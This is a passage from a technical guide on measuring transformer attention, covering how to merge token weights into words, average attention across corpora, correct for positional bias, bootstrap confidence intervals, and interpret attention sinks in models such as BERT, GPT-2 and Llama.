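One remedy is to divide each word's weight by the share it would get under even attention, which is its number of tokens divided by the number available to the query. In the row for "The", "unhappy" has the largest weight, 0.5, but also two of the four tokens, so its ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The ratio for "dog" is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6, and for "The" itself it is 0.4. By this measure, "dog" gets more weight than it would under even attention, and "unhappy" gets the same. In a causal model, the available tokens are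 only those up to and including the query position.

The mean over a word's receiving tokens makes a similar correction. It is reasonable if the researcher labels it as weight per token and does not treat the values in a row as shares of attention. A third option is to compare only words with the same number of tokens.

The problem is larger in comparisons between languages. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl report that the original Gemma tokenizer averages 4.32 characters per token in English, 2.98 in Swahili and 1.68 in Japanese. A Swahili word will therefore usually have more tokens than an English word of the same length, and would receive more summed attention even from a head that ignored content.

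### Matching tokens to words

Most of the practical problems with the formula come from building the matrix $M$. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* describes four steps: the tokenizer normalizes the text, cuts it into word-like pieces, splits those pieces into tokens, and adds any special tokens. The second step, pre-tokenization, determines what the software counts as a word.

Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers' special powers* demonstrates two functions for recovering this information. `word_ids()` returns the index, counting from 0, of the word each token came from. In a sentence that begins "My name is Sylvain", BERT's tokenizer splits the name into "S", "##yl", "##va" and "##in", and all four get the index 3. Tokens that the tokenizer adds get `None`. The second function returns the character offsets where each token starts and ends in the original text, which are 12 and 14 for "##yl".

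Offsets and word numbers are not available in every version of the tokenizer library. Hugging Face's *Encoding*, which documents a release candidate for version 1.0, lists them as not yet available, so an earlier version is safer until they return.

Word numbers are convenient for one model, but they depend on its tokenizer. In *What is a "word"?*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, the answer is that some tokenizers split at spaces and others at spaces and punctuation. A study that compares models, or uses annotated text, should start from its own list of words and punctuation marks, with the characters each one covers, and match tokens to it by offsets:

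```
for each token j:
    if the tokenizer added j, or j is only white space:
        give j a column of its own in M
    else:
        remove spaces from both ends of j's character span
        for each word w in the list:
            M[j, w] = share of the span's characters that lie in w
D = diagonal matrix of the column sums of M
```

Token positions must refer to the full sequence that the model processes. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) locates idioms in prompts for Qwen3-8B by mapping character offsets to token positions in the whole prompt, including the chat template. Positions found by tokenizing the sentence alone will point to the wrong cells in the attention matrix of the formatted prompt.

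Several kinds of text need particular care:

- **Leading spaces.** GPT-2 and many later models attach a space to the token that follows it, so " dog" and "dog" are different tokens. Depending on the settings, the offsets may include the space, which is why the procedure removes it. Starting a new word at every leading space is a tempting shortcut, but it joins the full stop in "dog." to "dog". The "##" marks work only for tokenizers like BERT's.
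- **Punctuation.** Each mark should be a separate unit. Some heads put much of their weight on commas and full stops, and merging a full stop with the last word of the sentence would make that word look heavily attended.
- **Contractions.** BERT's tokenizer cuts "don't" into "don", an apostrophe and "t", but the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English, divides it into "do" and "n't". The token "don" then covers parts of two words. The simplest solution is to treat the whole contraction as one word.
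- **Numbers.** Some tokenizers make every digit a token, and others group up to three. Their pre-tokenizers may also count each group as a word, so `word_ids()` can divide "2026" into several. GPT-2's rules separate digits from letters, which makes "81s" two words. A researcher's own list can keep a number such as "1,250.50" in one piece.
- **Languages written without spaces.** A tokenizer that looks for spaces may treat a whole Thai or Japanese clause as one word, while BERT's treats each Chinese character as one. These languages need a separate program to find word boundaries, and such programs often disagree. Some tokenizers also divide a single character among several tokens, all of which belong to the word that contains the character.

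Ecosyste.ms' *BERT Attention Analysis*, a copy of the instructions for Clark and colleagues' code, describes a way to avoid matching tokens to words afterward. The user supplies the text as a list of words, and the program tokenizes each word separately and merges the weights of its tokens. No token can then cross a word boundary, but the tokens can differ from those BERT would get in ordinary text. For example, the Treebank splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", so BERT gets "do", "n", an apostrophe and "t".

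If a token crosses a word boundary, one solution is to divide its weight between the words. *Follow-up Attention* (2022), which compares how programmers and models read code, divides each token's attention equally among its characters. If a token with a weight of 0.3 has two characters in one word and one in the next, it contributes 0.2 to the first word and 0.1 to the second. The procedure above does the same, and the proof still holds because each token's shares add up to 1. But nothing suggests that a model's use of a token is split equally among its characters.

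Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl instead merge tokens into the shortest segments whose boundaries don't split any token. If one tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula" and another into "form" and "ula", the shared segments are "form" and "ula". Applying the same idea to a single model and a list of words means merging any two words that share a token. This avoids dividing a token between words in arbitrary fractions, but a segment may cover several words or, in the worst case, the whole text.

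### Attention inside a word

The diagonal of the word matrix includes both each token's attention to itself and the attention between parts of the same word. The diagonal cell for "unhappy" is 0.50, of which 0.10 is the average attention of "un" and "##happy" to themselves and 0.40 is the average attention from one to the other. The diagonal cell for "dog" is 0.1 and includes only the token's attention to itself. Split words therefore tend to have larger diagonal cells than whole words, and comparing the two is misleading unless the researcher separates tokens' attention to themselves from attention between parts of a word.

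Attention between the parts of a word also varies greatly by layer. Kaplan and colleagues measured it for 5,571 two-token words in Llama 2 7B. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, and then the weight fell by up to about 90%. Single-token words attended to the token before them less than this in the early layers, but more in the later ones. This fits the idea that the model assembles a word early and then relies less on its parts. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) identified first-layer heads in GPT-2 that help link such parts.

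Whether to keep the diagonal depends on the question. Clark and colleagues were looking for grammatical links between words, so for each word they took the other word that received the most weight. Wu and colleagues kept only the cells below the diagonal, because when the eyes jump back to an earlier word, two different words are involved. Their 148 sentences gave 7,421 such pairs. A general record of a head's attention should include the diagonal, preferably as two numbers, one for tokens' attention to themselves and one for attention between different tokens of the same word.

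The attention a word gives itself can also be informative. In *Logion*, Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT model on premodern Greek and found a head that links the particle *men* ("on the one hand") to the corresponding *de* ("on the other hand"). When no *de* followed, *men* attended most to itself in 92% of cases. Removing the diagonal would hide this pattern, and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 would also exaggerate the links to other words. If *men* gave 0.90 of its attention to itself and 0.06 and 0.04 to two unrelated words, rescaling would raise those two weights to 0.60 and 0.40, and the head would appear to link *men* strongly to words unrelated to it.

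## Averaging over a corpus

After merging, each text has one word matrix per head, and researchers then combine these matrices across texts. They average by position, word type, token class, or distance. These averages measure different things, and changing the divisor can reverse a ranking of words.

### Three averages

Let $A_{ij}(x)$ be the weight that query position $i$ gives to key position $j$ in text $x$, for one head. The positions can be tokens or merged words. The average by position is

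$$\bar A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_{ij}} \sum_{x} A_{ij}(x)$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of texts long enough to contain both positions. It answers questions such as how much weight position 10 usually gives to position 9, whatever the words are. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, computed this average for every head of BERT and two related models, in order to test how well the models work with fixed weights. In the base version of one of them, RoBERTa, about 90% of the average matrices had a diagonal pattern, with most positions attending to themselves or their neighbours.

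Averaging attention by position spreads a token's weight over many columns if the token's position varies between texts. For example, the separator at the end of a BERT input might be at position 20 in one text and 90 in another. Hassid and colleagues avoided this by always putting the separator in the last position, after the padding.

The average by word type is Adler and colleagues' matrix $P$, with word types in place of their token types. If $w_i$ is the word type at position $i$ and $N_s$ is the number of times type $s$ occurs as a query, then

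$$P_{st} = \frac{1}{N_s} \sum_{x} \; \sum_{i:\, w_i = s} \; \sum_{j:\, w_j = t} A_{ij}(x)$$

This gives the share of its weight that "bank" gives to "river", on average over all occurrences of "bank".

The same formula works for classes such as nouns, determiners and punctuation, with a class label in place of the word type. For relative distance, the average runs along a diagonal of the matrix:

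$$\bar A(d) = \frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} A_{i,\,i-d}(x)}{\text{number of pairs at distance } d}$$

Averages by part of speech or relative position can show how much weight a head gives to nouns, for example, or to the word three places back. They need the least data because each one pools many words.

A head that always attends to the previous word looks different in each average. Averaging by position gives a line just below the diagonal, and averaging by distance puts all the weight at distance 1. Averaging by word type shows "York" giving most of its weight to "New", because "New" is usually the word before it, not because the head detects place names.

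### Attention given and attention received

The rows of an average matrix show attention given, and the columns show attention received. In a standard model, each word gives a total of 1, so only how it divides that total can be informative. Vig and Belinkov measured what share of each GPT-2 head's attention came from each part of speech. In the first layers, the shares roughly matched how common each part of speech was in the corpus, because every occurrence contributed a total close to 1. The shares varied more in later layers, where many words put much of their weight on the first token, which Vig and Belinkov had excluded from the measurement.

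Words differ in how much attention they receive, but there are several ways to count it. Suppose every query can attend to eight occurrences of "the" and gives each a weight of 0.03. Only one query in a hundred can attend to "Paris", which occurs once in that query's context and gets a weight of 0.12.

| Measure | "the" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight per pair of positions | 0.03 | 0.12 |
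| Total weight, over queries that can see the word | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Total weight, over all queries | 0.24 | 0.0012 |

The mean per pair ranks "Paris" first, and both totals rank "the" first. The mean per pair is the right measure of whether a head favours a typical occurrence of a word. The total over all queries, which is what $P_{st}$ contains, measures how much of the head's weight goes to the word across the corpus. It equals the share of queries that can attend to the word multiplied by the average total for those queries, here $0.01 \times 0.12 = 0.0012$. A low $P_{st}$ can therefore mean that the head gives the word little weight even when it is present, or just that the word is rare. Adler and colleagues also define an average over only the contexts that contain both types, which removes this ambiguity.

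### Running sums and counts

One pass over the corpus is enough for all these averages, if the program keeps sums and counts separately and divides only at the end:

```
for each document x:
    A = the head's matrix on x
    for each query position i:
        s = word type at i
        N[s] += 1
        for each key position j that i can see:
            t = word type at j
            S_pos[i, j]  += A[i, j];   C_pos[i, j]  += 1
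            S_type[s, t] += A[i, j];   C_type[s, t] += 1
            S_dist[i-j]  += A[i, j];   C_dist[i-j]  += 1

average by position       = S_pos / C_pos
mean weight per pair      = S_type / C_type
total weight per query    = S_type[s, t] / N[s]
average by distance       = S_dist / C_dist
```

The counts include visible pairs with a weight of zero or nearly zero, but not pairs that the causal mask blocks. Counting the blocked pairs as zeros would lower every mean per pair. In a text of four tokens, for example, only 10 of the 16 pairs are visible. Averaging each batch separately and then averaging the results also gives the wrong mean if the batches contain different numbers of pairs.

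### Counting by occurrence or by document

The algorithm gives every occurrence of a word the same influence, so a document that repeats the word many times can dominate the average. Suppose a word receives a weight of 0.1 nine times in one document and 0.5 once in another. The average per occurrence is $(9 \times 0.1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.14$. Averaging within each document first and then across documents gives $(0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.30$.

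Both numbers are correct, but the first describes a random occurrence of the word and the second describes a random document that contains it. Vig and Belinkov added up all the weights in the corpus before dividing, so longer sentences counted for more. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) computed results for each document and then averaged them, so every document counted equally.

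The per-document average is often safer for studying how a head treats a word in general, because a single article about a person can contain most of the corpus's uses of that name. It is noisier, though, because a document with one occurrence counts as much as a document with fifty. A large gap between the per-document average and the average over all occurrences is worth reporting, because it means the head treats the word differently in documents that use it often.

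### Why early words look preferred

In a causal model, early tokens have larger column sums even if a head's weights don't depend on content, and averaging over queries does not remove this bias. For example, suppose a head processes a four-token text and spreads its weight evenly over the tokens available to each query. The first token receives 1 from its own query, then 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 from the later queries, an average of 0.52. The second token receives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, an average of 0.36. The averages for the third and fourth are 0.29 and 0.25. The early tokens have higher averages only because they receive weight from early queries, which divide their weight among fewer tokens.

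These figures already divide by the number of queries that can see each token. *KVpop* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of correction when training a model to predict which tokens will receive attention later. It averages only over queries at least a set distance after the token, and divides by the number of those queries. Dividing by all the queries in the text instead makes the bias worse. In the four-token example, the averages become 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) averages over all queries to look for heavily attended tokens, and notes that the causal mask gives early tokens an advantage.

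Longer texts make the difference larger. In a text of 128 tokens, the first token receives 5.4 times as much attention as the last, per query that can see it. This positional bias also affects averages per word. A word that always came fifth would receive about three times as much attention per query as one that always came hundredth, so words typical of opening sentences would look important. Bidirectional models such as BERT do not have this problem, because with even attention every token in a text of $n$ tokens receives $1/n$ from each query.

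Real heads also tend to favour nearby text, which can have the opposite effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how much attention later sentences give to each step in a model's written reasoning, describes both effects. A late sentence tends to score lower because it shares attention with more earlier sentences, but higher because it is closer to the sentences that follow it. In a text of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is at most 20 sentences from any later one, while sentence 20 can be up to 100 away. The paper's measure leaves out the four nearest sentences, which reduces the effect of proximity, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

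### Three corrections for position

Each correction compares the weight a word received with the weight we would expect it to receive:

$$R_t = \frac{\sum A_{ij}(x)}{\sum E_{ij}(x)}$$

Both sums run over all visible pairs in which the key is word type $t$, and $E_{ij}(x)$ is the expected weight. A ratio above 1 means the word received more attention than expected. The corrections differ in how they set $E$.

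**Even attention.** The simplest choice is $E_{ij} = 1/i$, the share each token would get if query $i$ spread its weight evenly. (In a layer with a sliding window, the number of tokens in the window replaces $i$ once the text is longer than the window.) All four tokens in the example then get a ratio of exactly 1. The correction fails for a head that attends by distance, such as the one in the table, where each token puts all its weight on the previous token and the first token puts it on itself.

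| Average received per query | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Previous-token head | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.71 | 0 |

The third token appears to be a strong favourite, although the head has no interest in content at all.

The baseline must also be averaged over the same queries as the measured weights. Dangal and Shakya found that the average weight on a token 80 positions back was between 0.0011 and 0.0021, and compared this with an even share of 1/80, or 0.0125. But a query with a token 80 positions behind it can attend to at least 81 tokens, and usually many more. If the queries were spread evenly over texts of 512 tokens, the even share would average about 0.0043. The measured weights would still be below it, but by a factor of two to four instead of six to eleven.

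**Matched positions.** Here $E_{ij}$ is $\bar A_{ij}$, the head's average by position. This compares a word only with other words at the same position and the same distance from the query. For the previous-token head, every word that receives any weight correctly gets a ratio of 1.

The position average needs many texts of similar length, but a coarser version is possible. Maiorca and colleagues ranked the parts of each document by the attention they received, divided the document into 50 stretches, and removed the average of each stretch. A word's position then no longer predicted the remaining attention. But this method can't separate a word's effect from its position's effect if the word always appears in the same place. A start token is always first, for example, so the method would remove its entire effect.

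A researcher can estimate each word's expected weight by running the same documents with their words in random order, keeping any start token in place, and averaging the weight each word receives. Shuffling preserves the words and their frequencies but destroys the grammar, so a ratio of observed to expected weight above 1 suggests that the word receives extra attention because of its context.

Besides the effect of position, this baseline can also remove a head's preference for particular words. If a head always attends to names, it may do so in shuffled text too, and the ratio will be close to 1. Maiorca and colleagues found that much of the pattern of attention survives shuffling. They measured how well a group of models that share a tokenizer agreed on which parts of a text receive attention, after removing the effect of position. The correlation was 0.83 for real text, 0.72 for shuffled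 words and 0.60 for random tokens. Shuffled text is therefore a good baseline for questions about word order and grammar, but a poor one for testing whether a head favours particular words.

### Frequent words and rare pairs

Common parts of speech, like common words, receive a large total because they occur often, so a GPT-2 head that gives nouns 21% of its attention, the average across heads, is unremarkable. For 13 of 16 parts of speech, however, Vig and Belinkov found at least one head that gave the part of speech more than double its average share. Comparing a head with the other heads removes the effect of frequency but hides any preference that all the heads share. Comparing the noun share with the proportion of visible tokens that are nouns would reveal a shared preference.

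Word frequency only partly explains which words receive attention. Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the attention pattern shared by many models using only properties of the words. Grammatical role was the best single predictor, and word frequency was a worse predictor than a word's predictability or its written form. Predictions from all the properties together had a correlation of 0.52 with the shared pattern, compared with 0.88 for a typical model's own attention.

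A table of every pair of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has about 2.5 billion cells per head. At 4 bytes per cell, it would take 10 GB per head, or about 1.5 TB for all 144 heads. Almost all the cells would be empty or average too few examples to be reliable. Keeping the 1,000 most common token types and grouping the rest as "other" reduces the table to 4 MB per head.

Without a minimum count, a list of the strongest word pairs will consist largely of pairs that rank high by chance. A pair that occurred once with a weight of 0.9 will rank above a pair that averaged 0.4 over a thousand occurrences. If the weights for a pair have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.1 after 4 independent occurrences and 0.02 after 100. There is no standard threshold, but it should apply to documents as well as occurrences. For example, requiring at least 100 occurrences in at least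 20 documents excludes a pair whose 100 occurrences all come from one article. The count should include visible pairs with tiny weights, or the threshold will favour pairs that the head attends to.

### Choosing the texts

Clark and colleagues' study of BERT is a useful precedent. They took 1,000 random segments from Wikipedia, each with at most 128 tokens from two consecutive paragraphs. They kept BERT's training format, with a separator after each paragraph, but did not hide any words. Most segments were close to 128 tokens long, so their attention weights were comparable.

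A corpus of this size has at most 128,000 tokens. That is plenty for averages by distance or for common classes such as full stops and commas, which occur thousands of times. It is too small for most word pairs, since a word that accounts for one token in 10,000 would occur only about 13 times. The segments are also too short to measure attention over more than 127 tokens. Clark and colleagues switched to newspaper text with grammatical annotations for their tests of grammar.

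Text length affects every average because the weights in each row sum to 1. If a query in a causal model attends evenly to all visible tokens, each gets a weight of 0.1 when the query is at position 10 and 0.002 when it is at position 500. Vig and Belinkov used 10,000 separate sentences with an average of 27.7 tokens, so their weights are not directly comparable with weights from full documents. When lengths vary, there is also less data for late positions. For one measure that relies on averages by position, Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence to have enough data at every position.

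Maiorca and colleagues took a window of 12,000 characters from a random point in each document. Their main corpus had 50 documents from each of 17 kinds of text. Cutting every document to its opening lines would also give equal lengths, but it would fill the corpus with titles and introductions.

The choice of corpus matters more for some kinds of average than for others. Hassid and colleagues tested RoBERTa with average attention matrices computed either from the task's own texts or from an unrelated collection of sentence pairs. Scores on five tasks differed by at most 0.01. This suggests that averages by position depend little on the corpus, although all the texts were English and somewhat different matrices could produce the same scores. Averages by word type are likely to depend more on the corpus, because "bank" has different neighbours in financial news and in geography textbooks.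 Averages for function words may not carry over to chat or code either. Dangal and Shakya point out that these words are probably less common there than in Wikipedia.

The choice of queries can matter more than the number of texts. Maiorca and colleagues used summaries of each head's attention to decide how many stored keys and values each head of Qwen3-8B should keep when memory was cut to a quarter. The model scored 61 on a benchmark for long texts when the summaries used queries from ordinary reading of the text, and 95 when they used queries recorded while the model repeated the text. The first score was lower because queries from ordinary reading were poor predictors of what the model would need later. Too small a sample was not the cause, since both kinds of summary varied little between documents.

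### Confidence intervals

The simplest way to find out how uncertain an average is would be to treat every occurrence as a separate observation, but this makes the average look far too precise. Occurrences in one document share a topic, an author and often the same surrounding words, so the tenth occurrence of a name adds less information than the first. If each document has $m$ occurrences and the correlation between weights within a document is $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent occurrences by a factor of

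$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For 100 documents with 50 occurrences each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The 5,000 occurrences are equivalent to about 850 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.4 times the naive one.

The usual remedy is the bootstrap, applied to whole documents:

```
save the sum S[x] and the count C[x] for every document x
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw as many documents as the corpus has, with replacement
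    record (sum of their S) / (sum of their C)
95% interval = from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile
```

For an average per document, the program records the mean of $S[x]/C[x]$ instead. To compare two heads, it should use the same draw of documents for both and record the difference, because a document that raises one head's average may raise the other's too. The sums for class averages take little space. With 20 classes, 144 heads and 1,000 documents, they need about 230 MB at 4 bytes each, plus the counts.

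Maiorca and colleagues resampled documents in this way. Across 850 documents, the average correlation between one model's attention pattern and the consensus of 66 others was 0.867, with a 95% interval of about ±0.003. Dangal and Shakya instead tested differences between distances using the averages of ten random samples. This avoids treating every weight as independent, but all ten samples came from the same test set, so the tests do not measure how much the results would change with other texts.

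A confidence interval also doesn't account for searching many averages for the largest. A researcher who checks 144 heads for 20 classes has 2,880 averages, and the largest will tend to be too high by chance. Choosing the head on one half of the documents and measuring it on the other half removes this error.

### Averaging over heads and layers

Many studies then average over all the heads in a layer or in the whole model. If one head puts all its weight on the previous token and another puts all of it on the first token, their average puts half on each, which describes neither head. The average also counts all heads equally, although each head multiplies its weights by its own value vectors and some heads output much larger vectors than others.

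Maiorca and colleagues took 67 models from many developers and averaged the attention each token received over all queries and heads. They first multiplied each weight by the size of the vector the head would write from that token. For the same document, the pattern in one model closely matched the consensus of the others (the correlation of 0.867 above), while for different documents the correlation was about 0.02. Leaving out the vector sizes barely changed the agreement. An average over all heads therefore contains a good deal of information about the text but much less about how models differ.

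They also averaged over tokens while keeping the heads separate. With the vector sizes included, this average shows how much each head contributes. Plain attention weights would give every head the same score, because each head's weights sum to 1 for every query. The profile of head contributions was nearly identical in two halves of the documents, with a correlation of 0.99 after grouping heads by depth, but models of different architectures had an average correlation of only 0.37.

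Averaging over layers hides differences too. In GPT-2, Vig and Belinkov found that the five heads that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three layers, while the top five for determiners were all in the first four. Dangal and Shakya averaged over every head and layer to measure how attention falls with distance, and also measured how widely each layer spread its weight. In OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, attention in layer 1 was as spread out as an even split over about 50 tokens, compared with about two tokens by layer 23.

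## Attention to first tokens, separators and punctuation

In many models, heads that do very different things have similar average attention matrices, with large values in one column, for the first token, a separator or a full stop, and small values everywhere else. These tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention but carry little relevant content. According to Su and colleagues' survey, the first token gets the largest share in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used language models.

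A sink can hide the differences between heads. Suppose one head gives 0.90 of its weight to the first token, 0.08 to nouns and 0.02 to verbs, and another gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The cosine similarity of the two rows is 0.996 with the first token and 0.47 without it.

Sinks can also make ordinary words look important. GPT-2's tokenizer adds no start token, so the first word of each text usually becomes the sink. If "The" opens one text in five and gets a weight of 0.6 each time, this adds 0.12 to its total attention averaged over texts, even if the head gives it almost no weight everywhere else.

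### The separator in BERT

Clark and colleagues described this pattern in BERT in 2019. Separators got over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with the 1/64 expected if attention were spread evenly. Heads in the early layers attended more to the marker at the start of the text, and heads in the deepest layers attended more to full stops and commas.

More than 90% of the attention from separators went to separators. This suggests that they don't gather a summary of the text for other heads to use, since they would then be expected to spread their attention over the whole segment.

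Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small, which fits this idea. But gradients only describe the effect of small changes, so this does not show that deleting the separator would be harmless.

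### The first token in generative models

In models with a causal mask, the usual sink is the first token, which is the only one that every query position can attend to. The standard measure is the sink rate, from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, it is

$$\bar\alpha_k^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{\,l,h} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\bar\alpha_k^{\,l,h} > \epsilon\right]$$

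The left formula gives the average weight that position $k$ receives from the queries that can attend to it. The right one gives the sink rate, the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and used texts of 64 tokens. The table shows their sink rates for the first token.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
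|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The sink remains when the tokens are random, so it does not depend on the meaning of the text. It disappears from three of the models when every token is the same, because every position then has the same vector. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, which probably explains why its sink persists.

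*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that sink rates are comparable only between texts of the same length. If a head spread its weight evenly, the first token would receive 0.07 on average in a text of 64 tokens. In a text of nine tokens it would receive 0.31, so the head would count as having a sink.

The share of heads counted as having a first-token sink also depends on the threshold $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks in 46% of heads in LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.

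Sinks are also spread unevenly across layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes broad attention in roughly the first fifth of a model's layers, strong sinks from there to about 85% of its depth, and more local attention at the end. An average over all layers therefore mostly reflects the sinks in the middle layers.

### Finding sinks in other places

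The sink rate for the first token misses sinks at other positions and can miss a sink split between two tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore also measures how concentrated the column sums of the attention matrix are, regardless of which tokens they belong to.

Su and colleagues describe a test that counts a token as a sink if its column sum exceeds the mean by a large factor, such as 1,000. A factor of 1,000 is too high for most corpus studies, because the mean column sum is 1 and no column can sum to more than the number of tokens. With that factor, no token in a 512-token text could count as a sink.

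A large column in the attention matrix may indicate a sink, or it may come from a token that is useful to the head, such as a name. Changing the token at a given position helps distinguish these cases. Kiya and colleagues swapped the start token with the token at position 16. In Llama-2-7B, the sink rate at position 16 rose from almost 0 to 76%, but the first position, which now held an ordinary token, still had a rate of 92%. Both the start token and the first position can therefore produce a sink.

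The first position is special because the causal mask forces its token to attend only to itself. When Kiya and colleagues imposed the same restriction on position 16, in texts without a start token, the sink rate there rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2-7B. It also rose in the other four models, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. A similar process may explain sinks on punctuation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in early layers, whatever comes before them.

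Some researchers look for sinks in the token vectors instead, because the vectors of sink tokens often have a few enormous entries, called massive activations. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the start token in LLaMA3-8B, the massive activations disappeared and the sink rate fell from at least 85% to 0. But sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different way of rescaling its vectors. Its largest entry was 153, compared with 3,818 in the standard version, but its sink rate was higher, at 61% compared with 46%. Searching only for massive activations could miss such sinks, so checking the attention weights as well is safer.

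A sink may not stay in one position. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks over many steps, and *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes sinks that appear, move and vanish between those steps. Averaging attention over the steps would obscure where the sinks were at each step.

### Why sinks form

The most common explanation is that softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add at a position. Attending to a sink token lets the head add almost nothing, because sink tokens usually have small value vectors.

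*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax model to put nearly all its attention on the start token at some positions. In the paper's task, the model must output zero at every position except one, marked by a trigger token, where it must output the mean of all the tokens so far except the start token. If a one-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, it would have to shrink their value vectors to almost nothing, and could then no longer compute their mean at the trigger. The start token is the only one whose content the model never needs, so any one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must give it nearly all the weight at every non-trigger position. With ReLU attention, which does not make rows sum to 1, a model can solve the task with no weight on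 the start token.

For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. But experiments with real language models also suggest that normalization causes sinks. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which has no normalization, and found no sinks. Su and colleagues report that adding 1 to the softmax denominator cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, and that replacing softmax with Softpick reduced the sink rate to zero.

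However, softmax alone does not produce sinks. Sun and colleagues compared models with different head sizes, all using softmax, and the sink rate was 4% when queries and keys had 8 entries and 46% when they had 128. They argue that small heads have too little room to separate the sink's key from the others. They also found that adding a learned gate, controlled by the current token, to a head's output sharply reduces sinks, even though each row of attention weights still sums to 1. This fits the softmax explanation, because the gate can shut off the head's output without a sink.

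#### Are heads resting?

Individual heads provide good evidence for Clark and colleagues' idea of a resting place. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that has varied attention patterns on computer code but puts its weight on the first token in Wikipedia text, so an average over Wikipedia alone would make the head look inactive.

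A competing explanation is that the model uses sinks to store information for later. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) lists both explanations. In a causal model, the first token cannot collect information from the rest of the text, because it can attend only to itself. The storage explanation is more plausible for punctuation in the middle of a text, which can attend to everything before it.

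Heads with strong sinks can still be useful. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from a model that processes video, audio and text. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 raised accuracy by 1.4%, but removing one with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.9%. Yoo and colleagues take this as evidence that sinks do more than absorb spare attention. The result is also what we would expect if some heads contribute little at most positions but are important at a few.

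#### Do sinks limit mixing?

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention weight on a sink reduces how much information is mixed between positions. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and after many layers the vectors may become too similar to be useful. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much more when they left out the start token.

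Removing the start token can also damage a model in other ways, which confounds this experiment. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models with a start token always in first position. When they removed it from one of these models, the sink rate fell from 91% to almost 0, but the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could therefore be partly a result of such damage.

Their other evidence is that sinks increase with context length and model size, as the brake account predicts. Small models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts had many. For model size, the LLaMA 3.1 figures support the prediction, but Gu and colleagues found a clear increase in only one of five model families. Their lower threshold of 0.3 may explain part of this difference, since most heads in the LLaMA models already exceed it.

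Sun and colleagues' models without sinks predicted text about as well as models with them, which is evidence against the idea that models need sinks. The results suggest instead that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words. But a gate could also limit mixing, so the results do not rule out that sinks usefully limit mixing in models without a gate.

These accounts are compatible. Softmax explains why the weight has to go somewhere, and the resting-place account explains when a head sends it to the sink. Experiments that changed the model and observed the sinks support both accounts. It is less certain that models learn sinks because sinks limit mixing.

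### How a sink distorted an average by distance

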